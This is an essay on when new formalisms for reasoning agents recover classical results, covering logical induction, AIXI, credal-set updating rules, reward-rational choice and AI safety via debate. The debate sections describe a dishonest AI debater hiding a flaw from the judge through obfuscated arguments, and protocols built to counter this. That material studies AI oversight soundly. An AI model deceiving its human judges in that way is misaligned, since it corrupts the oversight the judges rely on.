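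A recovery is exact if New(e(x)) = Old(x) for every problem x that the old theory covers. Any theorem about the old answers then holds for the new ones. Reflective oracles give an exact recovery, since the players' probabilities form a Nash equilibrium, not just an approximate one. Infra-Bayesian updating does too, since it gives the ordinary Bayesian posterior whenever the belief is a single distribution.

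A recovery is asymptotic if the new formalism produces answers New₁(e(x)), New₂(e(x)), … that approach Old(x) as it gets more time, data or computation. The answers eventually stay within any given tolerance of Old(x), but the user may have no way of knowing when this happens.

A recovery is structural if the two theories' definitions have the same mathematical form, but the new objects violate the old theorems' assumptions or haven't been shown to satisfy them. For example, Coulomb's law for charges has the same form as Newton's law of gravitation, so physicists can reuse much of the mathematics, but two masses always attract while two electrons repel. The shared form suggests which theorems to look for, but each must still be proved for the new objects.

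### A market in mathematical claims

The main example of recovery in the limit in this field concerns probabilities for mathematical statements. Probability theory requires that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. This is a mathematical truth, so it follows from 1 + 1 = 2. A coherent reasoner must therefore be as sure of the digit as of the sum, but nobody is that sure before computing the digit.

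In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) looked for a computable way to assign sensible probabilities to such statements before anyone proves or refutes them. They imagined a market with shares in every sentence of a formal language. A share is worth $1 if its sentence is true and nothing if it is false, and its price on day n is the reasoner's probability for the sentence on that day. Meanwhile, a slow deductive process publishes theorems. By day n, for example, it might have published everything with a proof of at most n characters from the standard axioms of arithmetic.

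A trader is a program that decides each day what to buy and sell, given the prices so far. It is efficient if it can write its orders for day n in time polynomial in n. The orders must also vary continuously with the prices. Without this requirement, a trader could always make money on a sentence that is true exactly when its own price is below 50 cents, by buying it below 50 cents and selling it at any other price. If the orders are continuous, a trader that switches from buying to selling as the price rises must do nothing at some price in between.

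Garrabrant and colleagues measure a trader's success by valuing its holdings under every way of labelling sentences true or false that fits the theorems published so far and the rules for "and", "or" and "not". The trader exploits the market if, across all days and labellings, these values never fall below some fixed amount but have no upper limit.

For example, suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" is always 50 cents, and the deductive process proves it on day 10. A trader buys one share a day. By day 9 it has spent $4.50, and its shares could still turn out to be worthless. From day 10 on, every share is worth $1, so the trader is $5 ahead that day and gains 50 cents each day after.

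A trader can also exploit prices of sentences that the axioms never settle. Suppose the process proves "A or B" but never proves A or B separately. Ten shares of A at 20 cents and ten of B at 30 cents cost $5, but are worth at least $10 under every true/false labelling consistent with what has been proved.

A market is a logical inductor if no efficient trader exploits it. In works published in the 1930s, Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti defended the probability axioms by arguing that anyone whose betting prices violate them will accept bets that together lose money whatever happens. Garrabrant and colleagues weaken the classical requirement to avoid such losses, requiring protection only against traders that can work out their bets efficiently.

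The algorithm for producing such a market starts from a list of all efficient traders. On day n it combines the first n of them into one large trader, limiting their budgets so that the large trader can never lose more than $2 in total. It then finds prices at which the large trader can gain almost nothing that day, whatever turns out to be true. If any efficient trader could exploit the market, the large trader could too, but its total gains stay bounded, so no efficient trader can exploit the market.

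### Coherent eventually

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price of every sentence converges, and that the limiting prices form a coherent probability distribution over the consistent completions of the axioms. Each step of the proof describes a trader that would exploit the market if the result were false.

If a price kept falling below 40 cents and rising above 60, a trader could buy low, sell high and gain at least 20 cents each time. If the price of a theorem settled at 95 cents, a trader could buy a share every day after its proof and gain about 5 cents on each. If A and B can't both be true, and their prices settle at 30 and 40 cents while "A or B" settles at 60, a trader can buy a share of "A or B" and sell one each of A and B. This gains 10 cents, since the shares cancel out whether A, B or neither is true. The trader can do this every day, so "A or B" must settle at 70 cents.

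An algorithm that Abram Demski published in 2012 also achieves coherence in the limit. The main advantage of logical inductors is that they often learn patterns long before the deductive process can check them. Consider a slow program that always outputs 0, 1 or 2, although nobody can prove this for all inputs at once. For each number n, the statement that it does so on input n is a theorem, but checking it by running the program may take far longer than n days. The price of the nth statement on day n still approaches $1 as n grows, because if it dropped below 95 cents infinitely often, a trader could keep profiting by buying shares and waiting for the proofs.

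### No guarantee for any particular day

These results don't constrain the prices on any given day. If someone changes a logical inductor's prices on finitely many days, it is still a logical inductor, because traders can gain only a limited amount from finitely many mistakes. So a sentence and its negation could both cost $1 for the first million days.

Anyone who uses the prices in the meantime can't rely on the ordinary theorems of probability. Suppose A costs 60 cents today and its negation costs 50 cents. An agent that calculates the value of a guaranteed $10 by considering the two cases separately gets 0.6 × 10 + 0.5 × 10 = $11.

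The agent also cannot calculate how long to wait. Suppose a program could take any sentence and any ε and compute a deadline after which the price would stay above 1 − ε if the sentence were a theorem. One could then determine whether any sentence is a theorem by running two searches at once, one for a proof and the other for an ε and a day after its deadline on which the price is at most 1 − ε. If the sentence is a theorem, the first search succeeds. If not, the second does, because a logical inductor's limiting price for a sentence without a proof is below $1. But no program can determine whether any given sentence of arithmetic is a theorem, so the deadlines are uncomputable.

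Calibration, another classical standard, is recovered only under an extra condition. A reasoner is calibrated if, for example, about 70 percent of the statements it gives a probability of 70 percent are true. Suppose the truth of one sentence depends on an unpredictable digit of π, the truth of the next ten depends on a second digit, the truth of the next hundred depends on a third, and so on. A reasoner that can't compute the digits should give every sentence a probability of 1/2. But each new group makes up about nine tenths of all the sentences so far, so the share of true sentences keeps swinging between high and low values. Garrabrant and colleagues recover calibration for sequences where this share settles down, and have related results for cases where the market gets good feedback about earlier sentences.

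The paper acknowledges that its algorithm uses resources inefficiently and has poor convergence bounds, and calls it "ultimately impractical". The algorithm's success in the limit shows that a computable reasoner can aim at coherent probabilities without contradiction, but not that a reasoner with a realistic amount of time would get close to them.

### A guarantee that the general agent loses

A new formalism can also reproduce an old definition without keeping the theorems that made the definition attractive. Hutter designed AIXI to extend Solomonoff's predictor to agents whose actions affect their environment, so an obvious check is whether AIXI predicts as well as Solomonoff's method.

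In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter considers an agent that guesses the next bit of a sequence in each round. It gets a reward of 1 for a right guess and 0 for a wrong one, and its guesses don't affect the sequence. If the agent knows the probability distribution that generates the bits, it always guesses the more probable bit, exactly as the best predictor does.

AIXI doesn't know the distribution, and neither does Solomonoff's predictor, but the predictor still comes with a strong guarantee. Let K be the length in bits of the shortest program for the true distribution, and let L be the number of errors one would expect from a predictor that knows the distribution. Solomonoff's predictor makes at most

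2K ln 2 + 2√(L K ln 2)

more errors than that on average. If K is 20 and the informed predictor makes a million errors, Solomonoff's makes fewer than 7,500 more. Hutter, in *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction*, also shows that no other method beats a deterministic version of this predictor by more than an additive square-root term.

If the sequence is completely predictable for someone who knows the program behind it, L is 0, and Solomonoff's predictor makes at most about 1.4K errors, or 28 when K is 20. For AIXI, Hutter could prove only that the number of errors is at most a constant times 2^K, and 2^K is more than a million when K is 20. *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000) derives this bound only for a simplified version of AIXI that looks one round ahead.

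The gap comes from how much each method can rule out after a mistake. Each of the predictor's hypotheses is a program that outputs a single next bit. When the predictor is wrong, programs with at least half of the remaining weight have output the wrong bit, so it discards them. The true program has weight 2^−K and is never discarded. After K errors, the total remaining weight is at most 2^−K, so there can't be many more errors than that.

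AIXI's hypotheses are programs that return rewards for guesses, and some would reward both guesses or neither. Suppose programs with 90 percent of the weight would reward neither guess this round, 6 percent would reward only a guess of 0, and 4 percent would reward only a guess of 1. The next bit is 1. AIXI guesses 0, gets no reward, and discards only the 6 percent that would have rewarded that guess. A predictor with just the last two groups of programs would discard 60 percent of its weight.

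Hutter's proof relies on a weaker fact. AIXI picks the guess that would be rewarded by the programs with the greatest combined weight. If the guess is wrong, AIXI discards those programs, which together weigh at least as much as the programs that would have rewarded the right guess. The true program is one of the programs that would have rewarded the right guess, so each error removes at least 2^−K of the weight. The total weight is at most 1, so AIXI can make at most 2^K errors.

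AIXI may do much better than this. Hutter couldn't construct a sequence on which it makes more errors than some constant times K, and he reported a "strong feeling (but only weak arguments)" that a better bound exists.

Restricting AIXI's hypotheses as well as its task recovers the predictor's guarantee. If its only hypotheses are environments that its actions can't affect, it becomes Solomonoff's predictor, and the old bound applies. But giving the general agent a prediction task doesn't restrict its hypotheses, so it still has to learn that its guesses don't affect the sequence and that exactly one guess is right each time.

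No agent can match the predictor's bound on tasks where actions matter. Suppose one of 2^20 passwords earns a reward and the others earn nothing. Whatever order an agent tries them in, at least one password will take more than a million attempts to find, although a program for each of these environments needs only about 20 bits. In another of Hutter's examples, the first action determines whether every later reward is 1 or 0, and the agent has no evidence about which action is good. Any agent that does well in one version of this environment fails completely in the other.

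Hutter also shows that AIXI's predictions converge to the true probabilities for the actions it takes. To choose well, AIXI also needs accurate predictions for the actions it rejects, and this convergence doesn't provide them. In *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009), he still wrote that AIXI would be a universal model of an optimal agent *if* the optimality theorems for induction and decision theory carried over to it.

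### Debate and polynomial space

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training AI systems by having two of them debate a question before a human judge. They supported the idea with an analogy to complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources a computer needs to solve them.

In the analogy, the human judge is replaced by an algorithm H that runs in time polynomial in the length of the question q. If H answers questions on its own, it can solve the problems in the class P. If a debater first offers an argument x for H to check, H can handle the class NP, which contains the problems whose solutions are easy to verify. If an opponent then replies with y, the answer to q is yes when some x makes H(q, x, y) accept for every y.

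Each further round adds another "there is" or "for every". When the number of rounds can grow polynomially, perfect play solves every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with polynomial memory and unlimited time. One such problem is working out who wins a board game with a limited number of turns. A game of 40 moves with 10 options at each move has 10^40 possible lines of play, but two perfect debaters need to show the judge only one.

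Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) found in *Debate is efficient with your time* that the judge doesn't have to read the whole debate. For a class of problems closely related to PSPACE, the number of bits the judge must inspect grows only as the logarithm of the input length. About 33 bits are enough to check the output of a circuit with a billion gates.

These are exact theorems about algorithmic judges and perfect debaters. For a human judge and trained AI systems, the result is recovered only in form. "AI safety via debate" (2018) calls the complexity arguments "analogies only" and says machine learning isn't expected to achieve all of PSPACE. One idea that carries over is that a judge can settle a dispute by examining only one disputed line of argument. The guarantee that the honest side wins doesn't carry over, because it depends on debaters who can compute anything.

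Work on debate in 2020 exposed this weakness. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that the product of two large primes is itself prime. She divides the possible factors into ranges and claims that none of the ranges contains a factor. Her opponent can use a fast test to learn that the number isn't prime, but to refute her he must pick the range that contains a factor, and nobody knows an efficient way to find it. A perfect debater would find the factor, so the PSPACE theorem still holds, but it doesn't help the honest debater.

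*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem with a different protocol. One debater, Alice, breaks her claim into subclaims. The other, Bob, estimates how likely each subclaim is to be true and doesn't have to find the false one. Alice picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low. The debate continues on that subclaim until it reaches a question a human can answer. Alice earns more the further off Bob's estimates are, provided she gets the direction of the error right.

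Suppose one of ten subclaims is false, and neither debater can tell which. Bob gives each a 0.9 probability of being true. Whichever one Alice picks is probably true, so Bob's estimate is off by only 0.1. If she hides the flaw in the same way in the next round, his estimate will be off by at most 0.01.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can keep a dishonest Alice's average winnings low without using much more computation than she does. An honest Alice can win if she can answer every subclaim in her own argument and the argument is stable. Stability means that if each subclaim's answer changes with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε. For example, suppose Alice argues that most studies find a drug effective, and two thirds of them do. Reversing a quarter of the positive studies, chosen at random, would remove the majority, so ρ is 4.

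The guarantee weakens as arguments get deeper. With d levels of subclaims, an honest Alice is guaranteed a payoff of at least 1/ρ^(d+1). If ρ is 4 and there are five levels, this is 1/4,096. To make honesty distinguishable from lying, Bob must keep Alice's unearned winnings below that, and the computation he needs grows with the inverse square of the limit. This alone multiplies his work by about 17 million.

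The theorem covers questions where the correct answer, whether yes or no, has a proof that someone can check quickly with the help of human judgement. Complexity theorists believe that this class is much smaller than PSPACE. Some correct arguments also lose because they aren't stable. An earlier version of the paper defined stability with conditional probabilities, which caused an error in the main theorem. The July 2026 version fixes the error by using the separate probability of each subclaim. The new protocol replaces the assumption of perfect debaters with more realistic conditions, but the theorem still treats the human's answers as correct by definition.

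### Infra-Bayesian choice and proof search

Kosoy found another structural match, between infra-Bayesian decisions and modal UDT, a version of UDT for agents that reason by proof. A modal UDT agent looks for proofs of statements of the form "if I take action a, my utility is at least u", then takes the action for which it can prove the highest u.

To write an infra-Bayesian choice in this form, Kosoy adds an imaginary perfect predictor who predicts the agent's action. The agent's belief allows every possible prediction. If the agent does something other than what was predicted, it gets the highest possible reward, 1. The agent judges acts by their worst case, so this addition never changes their value. An act that was worth 0.6 is now worth the smaller of 0.6 and 1, which is still 0.6.

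Let B_a be the set of distributions that fit the agent's belief and in which the predictor predicts action a with certainty. Let R_u be the set of distributions in which the predicted action has an expected reward of at least u. The infra-Bayesian agent chooses the action a for which B_a lies inside R_u at the highest u. B_a lies inside R_u when the agent's belief, together with the prediction of a, implies an expected reward of at least u.

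Suppose the agent thinks the chance of rain is between 0.2 and 0.4. Taking an umbrella gives 0.8 whatever the weather, while going without gives 1 if it stays dry and 0 if it rains. The implication holds up to u = 0.6 for going without, because the chance of rain could be as high as 0.4. It holds up to u = 0.8 for the umbrella, so the agent takes the umbrella, as the maxmin rule recommends.

The rewritten maxmin rule always gives the same choices as the original, so any theorem about those choices still applies. But it only resembles modal UDT, because one set lying inside another is not a formal proof. Appel and Kosoy's regret bounds, for instance, don't become theorems about agents that search for proofs. Kosoy checked the logical interpretation only for credal sets, though she expected it to hold for infradistributions in general.

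She points out another difference. In modal UDT, a statement about what an agent can prove is itself a sentence, so other agents can reason about it. For example, two agents that search for proofs can cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma because each proves something about what the other can prove. Kosoy's implication is a relation between two beliefs and not a belief itself, so it can't appear inside another belief. The analogy therefore doesn't reproduce this argument for cooperation.

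Proof-based agents also have a problem that the infra-Bayesian version avoids. If a proof-based agent can prove that it won't take an action, it can prove anything about what would happen if it did, so it needs a safeguard against acting on such proofs. The infra-Bayesian agent's belief allows every prediction, so B_a is never empty and the implication never holds merely because its premise is impossible. This results from how Kosoy built the imaginary predictor into the agent's belief, so it doesn't protect a proof-based agent.

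## Why can incompatible theories recover the same result?

Even exact recovery, the strongest kind, constrains a new formalism only on problems the old theory covers. On all other problems, the new formalism can give any answer.

A bad extension of a theory can easily recover the original as a special case. For example, a formalism could score each act by its expected utility plus k times the number of letters in the act's name. This is ordinary expected utility when k is 0, but when k is large, the agent prefers whichever act has the longest name. The way the formalism is built guarantees the recovery, so the recovery doesn't help distinguish a good extension from a bad one.

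### A bad rule that passes

Cheap recoveries are harder to spot when there is no parameter to set to zero. Suppose an agent's beliefs form a credal set. Let L be an act's lowest expected utility over the set and H its highest, and let the agent value the act at

L + 10(H − L).

If the set has only one member, L equals H, so the second term is zero and the rule is exactly expected utility. As with the maxmin rule, the restriction meets Nickles's condition that the operations make sense.

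In urn B, the probability of black is between 0.4 and 0.6. A $100 bet on black has an L of 40 and an H of 60, so the agent values it at 240. It values $200 in cash at 200, because L and H are both 200. The agent therefore chooses the bet over $200 in cash, even though the bet can't pay more than $100.

Any other number in place of the 10 recovers expected utility equally well. Using 0 gives the maxmin rule, and using 1 gives its optimistic counterpart.

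### Idle additions

Philosophers of science call a similar problem irrelevant conjunction. Suppose a theory T predicts an observation E with certainty. Then T combined with any unrelated claim X, such as that Napoleon disliked cats, also predicts E. If a successful prediction supports whatever implied it, E supports the combination of T and X as well as T.

Under Bayes' rule, evidence for a claim T can also raise the probability of T combined with an unrelated claim X. Suppose T implies E, T has a probability of 0.2, and E has a probability of 0.5. X is independent of both and has a probability of 0.1. Observing E raises the probability of T from 0.2 to 0.4 and the probability of T and X together from 0.02 to 0.04. But if T is true, the probability of X is still 0.1, so the combined claim became more probable only because T did.

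A formalism for credal sets splits in the same way, into a part that applies expected utility to sets with one member and a part that covers larger sets. Recovering expected utility supports the first part, which maxmin and the bad rule share. It supports the second part only if something connects the two parts, such as an axiom that both depend on.

### Four ways to update a credal set

The bad rule is a toy example, but economists have proposed serious rules for updating credal sets that also agree when the set contains a single distribution and can disagree when it contains more. Full Bayesian updating applies Bayes' rule to every distribution in the set. Maximum likelihood updating keeps only the distributions that gave the observed event the highest probability, then applies Bayes' rule to those.

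Kovach (2015), in *Ambiguity and Partial Bayesian Updating*, finds both rules too extreme. An agent that consults several experts keeps listening to one whose forecast was badly wrong if it uses full Bayesian updating, and ignores one who did nearly as well as the best if it uses maximum likelihood updating. Kovach's partial Bayesian updating keeps each distribution that gave the event at least ρ times the highest probability any distribution in the set gave it, for some ρ between 0 and 1. Cheng (2019), in *Relative Maximum Likelihood Updating of Ambiguous Beliefs*, instead moves the whole set towards the distributions that gave the event the highest probability. The agent applies Bayes' rule to every mixture αp + (1 − α)q, where p is one of those distributions and q is any distribution in the set. Setting ρ or α to 0 gives full Bayesian updating, and setting it to 1 gives maximum likelihood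 updating.

Take again the distributions A and B from the infra-Bayesian example, which gave an event probabilities of 0.5 and 0.01. The credal set contains both, along with all their mixtures. After observing the event, the agent chooses among four acts with these expected payoffs:

| Act | Payoff under A | Payoff under B |
|---|---|---|
| W | $50 | $50 |
| X | $70 | $45 |
| Y | $85 | $25 |
| Z | $88 | $0 |

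No act does better under B than under A, so the worst case is the remaining distribution with the lowest updated weight on A. That weight is 0 under full Bayesian updating, which keeps B itself, and 1 under maximum likelihood updating, which keeps only A.

Under partial Bayesian updating with ρ = 0.04, the agent keeps the mixtures that gave the event a probability of at least 0.04 × 0.5 = 0.02. The worst of these had an initial weight on A of about 0.0204, and updating on the event raises this to 0.0204 × 0.5 / 0.02 = 0.51. Under relative maximum likelihood updating with α = 0.1, the worst mixture had an initial weight on A of 0.1 and gave the event a probability of 0.05 + 0.009 = 0.059, so its updated weight on A is 0.05 / 0.059, or about 0.85.

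The worst-case values of the acts are then:

| Update rule | W | X | Y | Z | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full Bayesian | 50 | 45 | 25 | 0 | W |
| Partial Bayesian | 50 | 57.8 | 55.6 | 44.9 | X |
| Relative maximum likelihood | 50 | 66.2 | 75.8 | 74.6 | Y |
| Maximum likelihood | 50 | 70 | 85 | 88 | Z |

The four rules recommend four different acts. But if the agent starts with a single distribution, there is nothing to discard or pull it towards, so all four rules reduce to Bayes' rule. Hill notes in *Updating confidence in beliefs* (2022) that this is typical of update rules for sets of distributions.

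With only two distributions and their mixtures, every ρ gives the same set as some α, so the two intermediate rules differ only in parameterization. With three or more, the sets can have different shapes, and a compromise between two rules can produce a preference that neither rule produces. In an example from Kovach, an urn contains red, blue and yellow balls. The agent's set consists of all mixtures of three distributions, whose probabilities for red, blue and yellow are (0.45, 0.45, 0.1), (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) and (0.1, 0.3, 0.6). The agent learns that the ball isn't yellow and compares a bet that pays 10 on red with one that pays 10 on blue. Both bets are worth 2.5 under full Bayesian updating and 5 under maximum likelihood updating. Partial Bayesian updating with a ρ of one half drops the distributions nearest the third. This raises the worst case for red to 3 but leaves blue at 2.5, so the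 agent strictly prefers red.

The rules also agree on some larger sets. Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider studied sets they call rectangular, in which any probability of the event can be combined with any of the updated distributions. Discarding the distributions that give the event a low probability then has no effect on the updated set, because each has a counterpart that gives it the highest probability and leads to the same updated beliefs. So even agreement on all rectangular sets doesn't determine what to do in the example with A and B.

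### Which property of Bayes' rule to keep

These rules can all recover Bayes' rule because conditioning a single distribution has many properties at once, and each rule preserves a different one.

Suppose that after observing event E, an agent is indifferent between an act f and a sure payment of x. A Bayesian with one prior would also have been indifferent in advance between a sure payment of x and a plan that gives f if E occurs and x otherwise. A theorem by Pires, which Cheng restates, shows that for maxmin agents this property characterises full Bayesian updating. In the example, full Bayesian updating values act X at 45. A plan that gives X if the event occurs and $45 otherwise is worth 57.5 under A and 45 under B, so its worst case is also 45.

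The same Bayesian would remain indifferent between f and x if both plans gave a very large prize when E did not occur. Cheng proves that a version of this property characterises maximum likelihood updating. With a large prize outside E, the worst case is that E is likely, so the agent evaluates both plans using the distributions that gave E the highest probability. If the prize is $1,000, the plan that gives X when the event occurs is worth 535 under A and about 990 under B. Its worst case is therefore 535, the same as for a plan that gives $70 when the event occurs. Maximum likelihood updating also values X at $70.

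Neither property is defined in terms of Bayes' rule, and an agent with one prior satisfies both. An agent whose credal set contains more than one prior often has to give up one of them. The infra-Bayesian update preserves a third property, dynamic consistency.

Choosing the wrong property can have serious consequences. Hill considers an investor who knows nothing about a new drug, so her credal set allows every cure rate from 0 to 1. Full Bayesian updating leaves her just as ignorant however many early trials she sees, while maximum likelihood updating immediately gives her a single precise belief. Neither result seems reasonable after a small trial.

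Heyen (2017), in *Ambiguity Aversion under Maximum Likelihood Updating*, describes a stranger result, in which an agent sees the same evidence from two urns and comes to prefer the one it knows less about. Each urn holds one black ball, one white ball and a third ball that is black or white. A fair coin determined the third ball in the first urn, but nobody knows how the third ball in the second urn was chosen. Before any draws, a maxmin agent values a $1 bet on black at 1/2 for the first urn and 1/3 for the second. It then sees one black ball drawn from each urn and put back. The value for the first urn rises to 5/9, or about 0.56. If the agent keeps only the priors that gave black at least four fifths of the highest probability that any prior gave it, the value for the second urn rises to 7/12, or about 0.58.

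The choice of updating rule also affects results in applied economics. Beauchêne, Li and Li designed a scheme for persuading someone with signals of unknown reliability, and showed that it can beat any ordinary scheme if the receiver uses full Bayesian updating. Cheng found that in their example the scheme does worse than the best ordinary one if the receiver moves even slightly towards maximum likelihood updating. He then built another scheme that beats the best ordinary one under all of these rules.

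Hill proposes a more general rule, in which an agent holds a nested family of credal sets for different levels of confidence and applies a separate threshold to each. Like Kovach's and Cheng's rules, it includes full Bayesian and maximum likelihood updating as special cases. But these two contradict each other, so recovering both shows only that a general rule is flexible enough to reproduce either, not that it is correct. Hill's better argument is that his rule handles cases like the investor's.

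### A standard that every policy meets

A result can also be easy to recover because it is too weak. A policy is Pareto optimal in a class of environments if no other policy does at least as well in all of them and better in at least one. In *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures*, Hutter proved that AIXI has this property, which he calls a necessary condition for an agent that aims to be optimal. The proof is short. AIXI by definition maximises average reward under a prior that gives every environment some weight. A policy that did at least as well as AIXI in every environment and better in at least one would have a higher average, so no such policy exists.

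*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) showed that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments. This includes an idle policy, which always does nothing. If a clever policy did at least as well as the idle one in every environment and better in some, the two would have to act differently at some point. But the class includes an environment that leads both policies to that point, then gives a reward of 1 forever to an agent that does nothing there and 0 forever to any other. The idle policy does better in this environment, so the clever policy cannot do at least as well in all of them.

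Leike and Hutter call this a "buddy environment". A program for it needs to store only the history up to that point and one action, so the environment is computable even if the policy it favours is not. It also has a finite number of states, so the same problem arises in much smaller classes of environments. Hutter was right that an optimal agent must be Pareto optimal, but an agent that does nothing is also Pareto optimal.

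A stronger standard requires the highest average reward over all computable environments, weighted by a universal prior. AIXI meets this standard by definition if the average uses AIXI's own prior. That prior depends on which universal computer runs the programs, because different computers give them different lengths and weights. Leike and Hutter proved that for any computable policy, including doing nothing, there is a universal computer for which the policy scores arbitrarily close to the maximum. The prior can give high weight to environments where any departure from the policy leads to zero reward forever, as in the version of matching pennies with unknown rules. With such a prior, AIXI might predict only every third bit of a sequence correctly, which is worse than guessing at random. Solomonoff's predictor has no such problem, because changing the universal computer changes its error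 bound only by a constant.

Other standards do distinguish between agents. An agent is weakly asymptotically optimal if, in every computable environment, the average gap between its expected future reward and the best available one goes to zero. Laurent Orseau showed that AIXI does not meet this standard. Tor Lattimore designed BayesExp, an agent that meets it by exploring more. But Leike and Hutter doubt that this is a good standard either, because an agent can meet it by entering a trap it can't escape, where the best policy is simple and the rewards are low.

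### What makes a recovery costly?

A recovery provides more support if it could have failed. The bad rule for credal sets was certain to recover expected utility, because H − L is always 0 for a single distribution. Reflective oracles were very likely to give Nash equilibria in one-shot games, because their existence proof uses the same fixed-point argument as Nash's. Hutter's attempt to recover Solomonoff's error bound for AIXI was a real test, since the best bound he could prove was exponentially worse.

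The number of free choices a theory allows also matters. Kovach lets ρ vary from one event to another, so the same agent can use full Bayesian updating after one observation and maximum likelihood updating after the next. This makes it easier to fit people's choices, but a good fit is then weaker evidence for the rule. Cheng also has a version with a single α for all events, which needs an additional axiom and makes sharper predictions. AIXI's free choice is the universal computer, and Leike and Hutter's results show how much depends on it.

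Another good sign is that the old result follows from axioms that don't mention it. Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms are about preferences between acts, and adding back the full independence axiom gives expected utility. The bad rule violates one of their axioms, which requires an agent to prefer an act that pays more in every state, because $200 in cash always pays more than a $100 ticket. However, axioms don't always identify a single best theory, since full Bayesian and maximum likelihood updating each have axioms that never mention Bayes' rule. But the axioms give people specific questions to debate, such as whether missing a large prize should affect how an agent views the remaining acts.

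A converse theorem shows that a new formalism gives the old result only where it should, but not that its recommendations are good elsewhere. The equilibrium theorem for reflective oracles has a converse, and together they rule out both missing and spurious equilibria. But a bad rule can have a converse theorem too. An expected-utility maximiser's values for the two sides of a bet always add up to zero. Under the bad rule they add up to 19(H − L), which is positive for some bet whenever the credal set has more than one member. So the bad rule agrees with expected utility only on single distributions, as it should.

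### Many kinds of feedback in one formula

Reward learning, the study of how AI systems can infer what people want from their behaviour, provides a harder case. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, present about ten kinds of human feedback as special cases of one model. The person chooses an option c from a set C, and a grounding function ψ maps each option to a trajectory, meaning a course of behaviour for the robot. If r is the reward function the person has in mind, the probability of choosing c is

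P(c | r) = exp(β r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β r(ψ(c′))),

where the sum runs over all the options c′ in C, and β measures how reliably the person picks the better ones. If an option corresponds to several trajectories, the formula uses their average reward.

When a person compares two trajectories, C contains those two and ψ leaves them unchanged. When a person demonstrates a task, C contains every trajectory they could have shown. When a person decides whether to switch a robot off, the choice is between letting it continue and making it stay where it is. If β is 1, the person switches the robot off with probability 0.88 when continuing is worth 2 less than stopping, and with probability 0.12 when it is worth 2 more. A robot that someone switches off should therefore conclude that its plan was probably bad.

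Much of this recovery is easy because C, ψ and β can be different for each kind of feedback. Suppose a person nearly always picks the worse of two trajectories. This person doesn't fit the model under the natural grounding, but they do if we ground each option to the other trajectory. A grounding therefore needs support from outside the model. Jeon and colleagues sometimes provide this. They treat punishment as a choice of the trajectory the person expected over the one the robot followed, and cite experiments showing that people reward and punish relative to their expectations. But the expected trajectory may not have been observed, which leaves room to choose a convenient one.

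However, Jeon and colleagues' model doesn't exactly recover every earlier method. Rohin Shah and colleagues had shown how a robot can learn from the state of a room before it starts work. For example, an untrodden carpet suggests that people avoid walking on it. Their method adds up the probabilities of all the trajectories that could have led to the current state. Jeon and colleagues' model instead averages the rewards of those trajectories before applying the exponential. They describe the result as "almost the same", but the difference can be large. Suppose that β is 1, and that one state could have come from trajectories with rewards of 4 and 0, and another from two trajectories with rewards of 2 each. If each trajectory's probability is proportional to the exponential of its reward, adding up the probabilities gives the first state a probability of 0.79, while averaging the rewards gives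 it 0.5.

Jeon and colleagues say that they also had to modify the original methods for off-switches and for reward and punishment, and that their model won't apply to all kinds of feedback. These problems weaken the claim that the model unifies earlier work, but they also show that it has some content, because a model that could fit anything would not have needed the changes.

The best arguments for the model are about what else follows from it. Jeon and colleagues derive its exponential form as the maximum-entropy distribution, roughly the one with the fewest additional assumptions, for a person whose choices are on average within some margin of the best, so the form is more than a convenient choice. Applied to language, the model also gives an established theory of how listeners work out what speakers mean. Suppose a robot is told "Do not go into the water" and could obey by either staying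 still or walking around the water. Someone who wanted it to stay still would probably have said so. If the preferred behaviour is worth 1, the other is worth 0, β is 2 and the only alternative instruction was to stay still, the person would give the instruction about water with probability 0.73 if they wanted the robot to walk and 0.27 if they wanted it to stay still. The robot should therefore walk around the water. This inference comes from treating speech as a choice among options, the same assumption that the model makes about off-switches.

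Using one formula also lets a robot combine different kinds of feedback by multiplying their probabilities, if they are independent given the reward. The robot can also learn from which kind of feedback a person chose to give. For example, if someone switches it off when they could have corrected its movement, that suggests stopping was the better response. The robot can also calculate which kind of feedback to ask for next. In Jeon and colleagues' experiments, the most informative choice was to start with demonstrations and switch to comparisons later, the same order that two earlier projects had chosen by hand. Because the calculation could have favoured a different order, this agreement supports the model more than another special case would, although it covers only the environments they tested.

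## When is a departure from a classical result justified?

A formalism that gave the same answer as classical theory to every problem would just be classical theory in new notation. Theorists build new formalisms because some classical assumption fails for the agents they want to study, and in those cases they want a different answer. For example, maxmin expected utility is only worth having because it gives a different answer from expected utility about Ellsberg's urn B. But a different answer can also be a mistake, and proving that a formalism matches classical theory on the old problems doesn't show whether its new answers are right.

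A disagreement is a principled departure if we can trace it to a classical assumption that fails in the new setting. To check this, we can ask which assumption fails, whether restoring it also restores the classical result, and what the departure gains. For urn B, the failing assumption is that a single probability distribution describes the agent's beliefs. Restoring it recovers expected utility exactly. The departure gains the agent a guaranteed minimum expected payoff, provided the true mix of balls is in its set.

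### Evidence that stays uncertain

Bayesian conditioning assumes that the agent becomes certain of whatever it observes. Schwarz describes this as perfect sensitivity to some aspect of the world, meaning that the agent is certain to update on E if E is true and certain not to if E is false. *Superconditioning* (2024) illustrates the difficulty with the example of someone who glances at a chair in a dimly lit room. She may become more confident that the chair is green without becoming certain of that, or of anything else that captures what she saw.

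The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a rule for such cases. Let B be the claim that the chair is green and A the claim that it belonged to her grandmother. The glance changes the probability of B to a new value P′(B) but leaves the probabilities conditional on B and on not-B alone. Then

P′(A) = P(A | B) P′(B) + P(A | not-B) P′(not-B).

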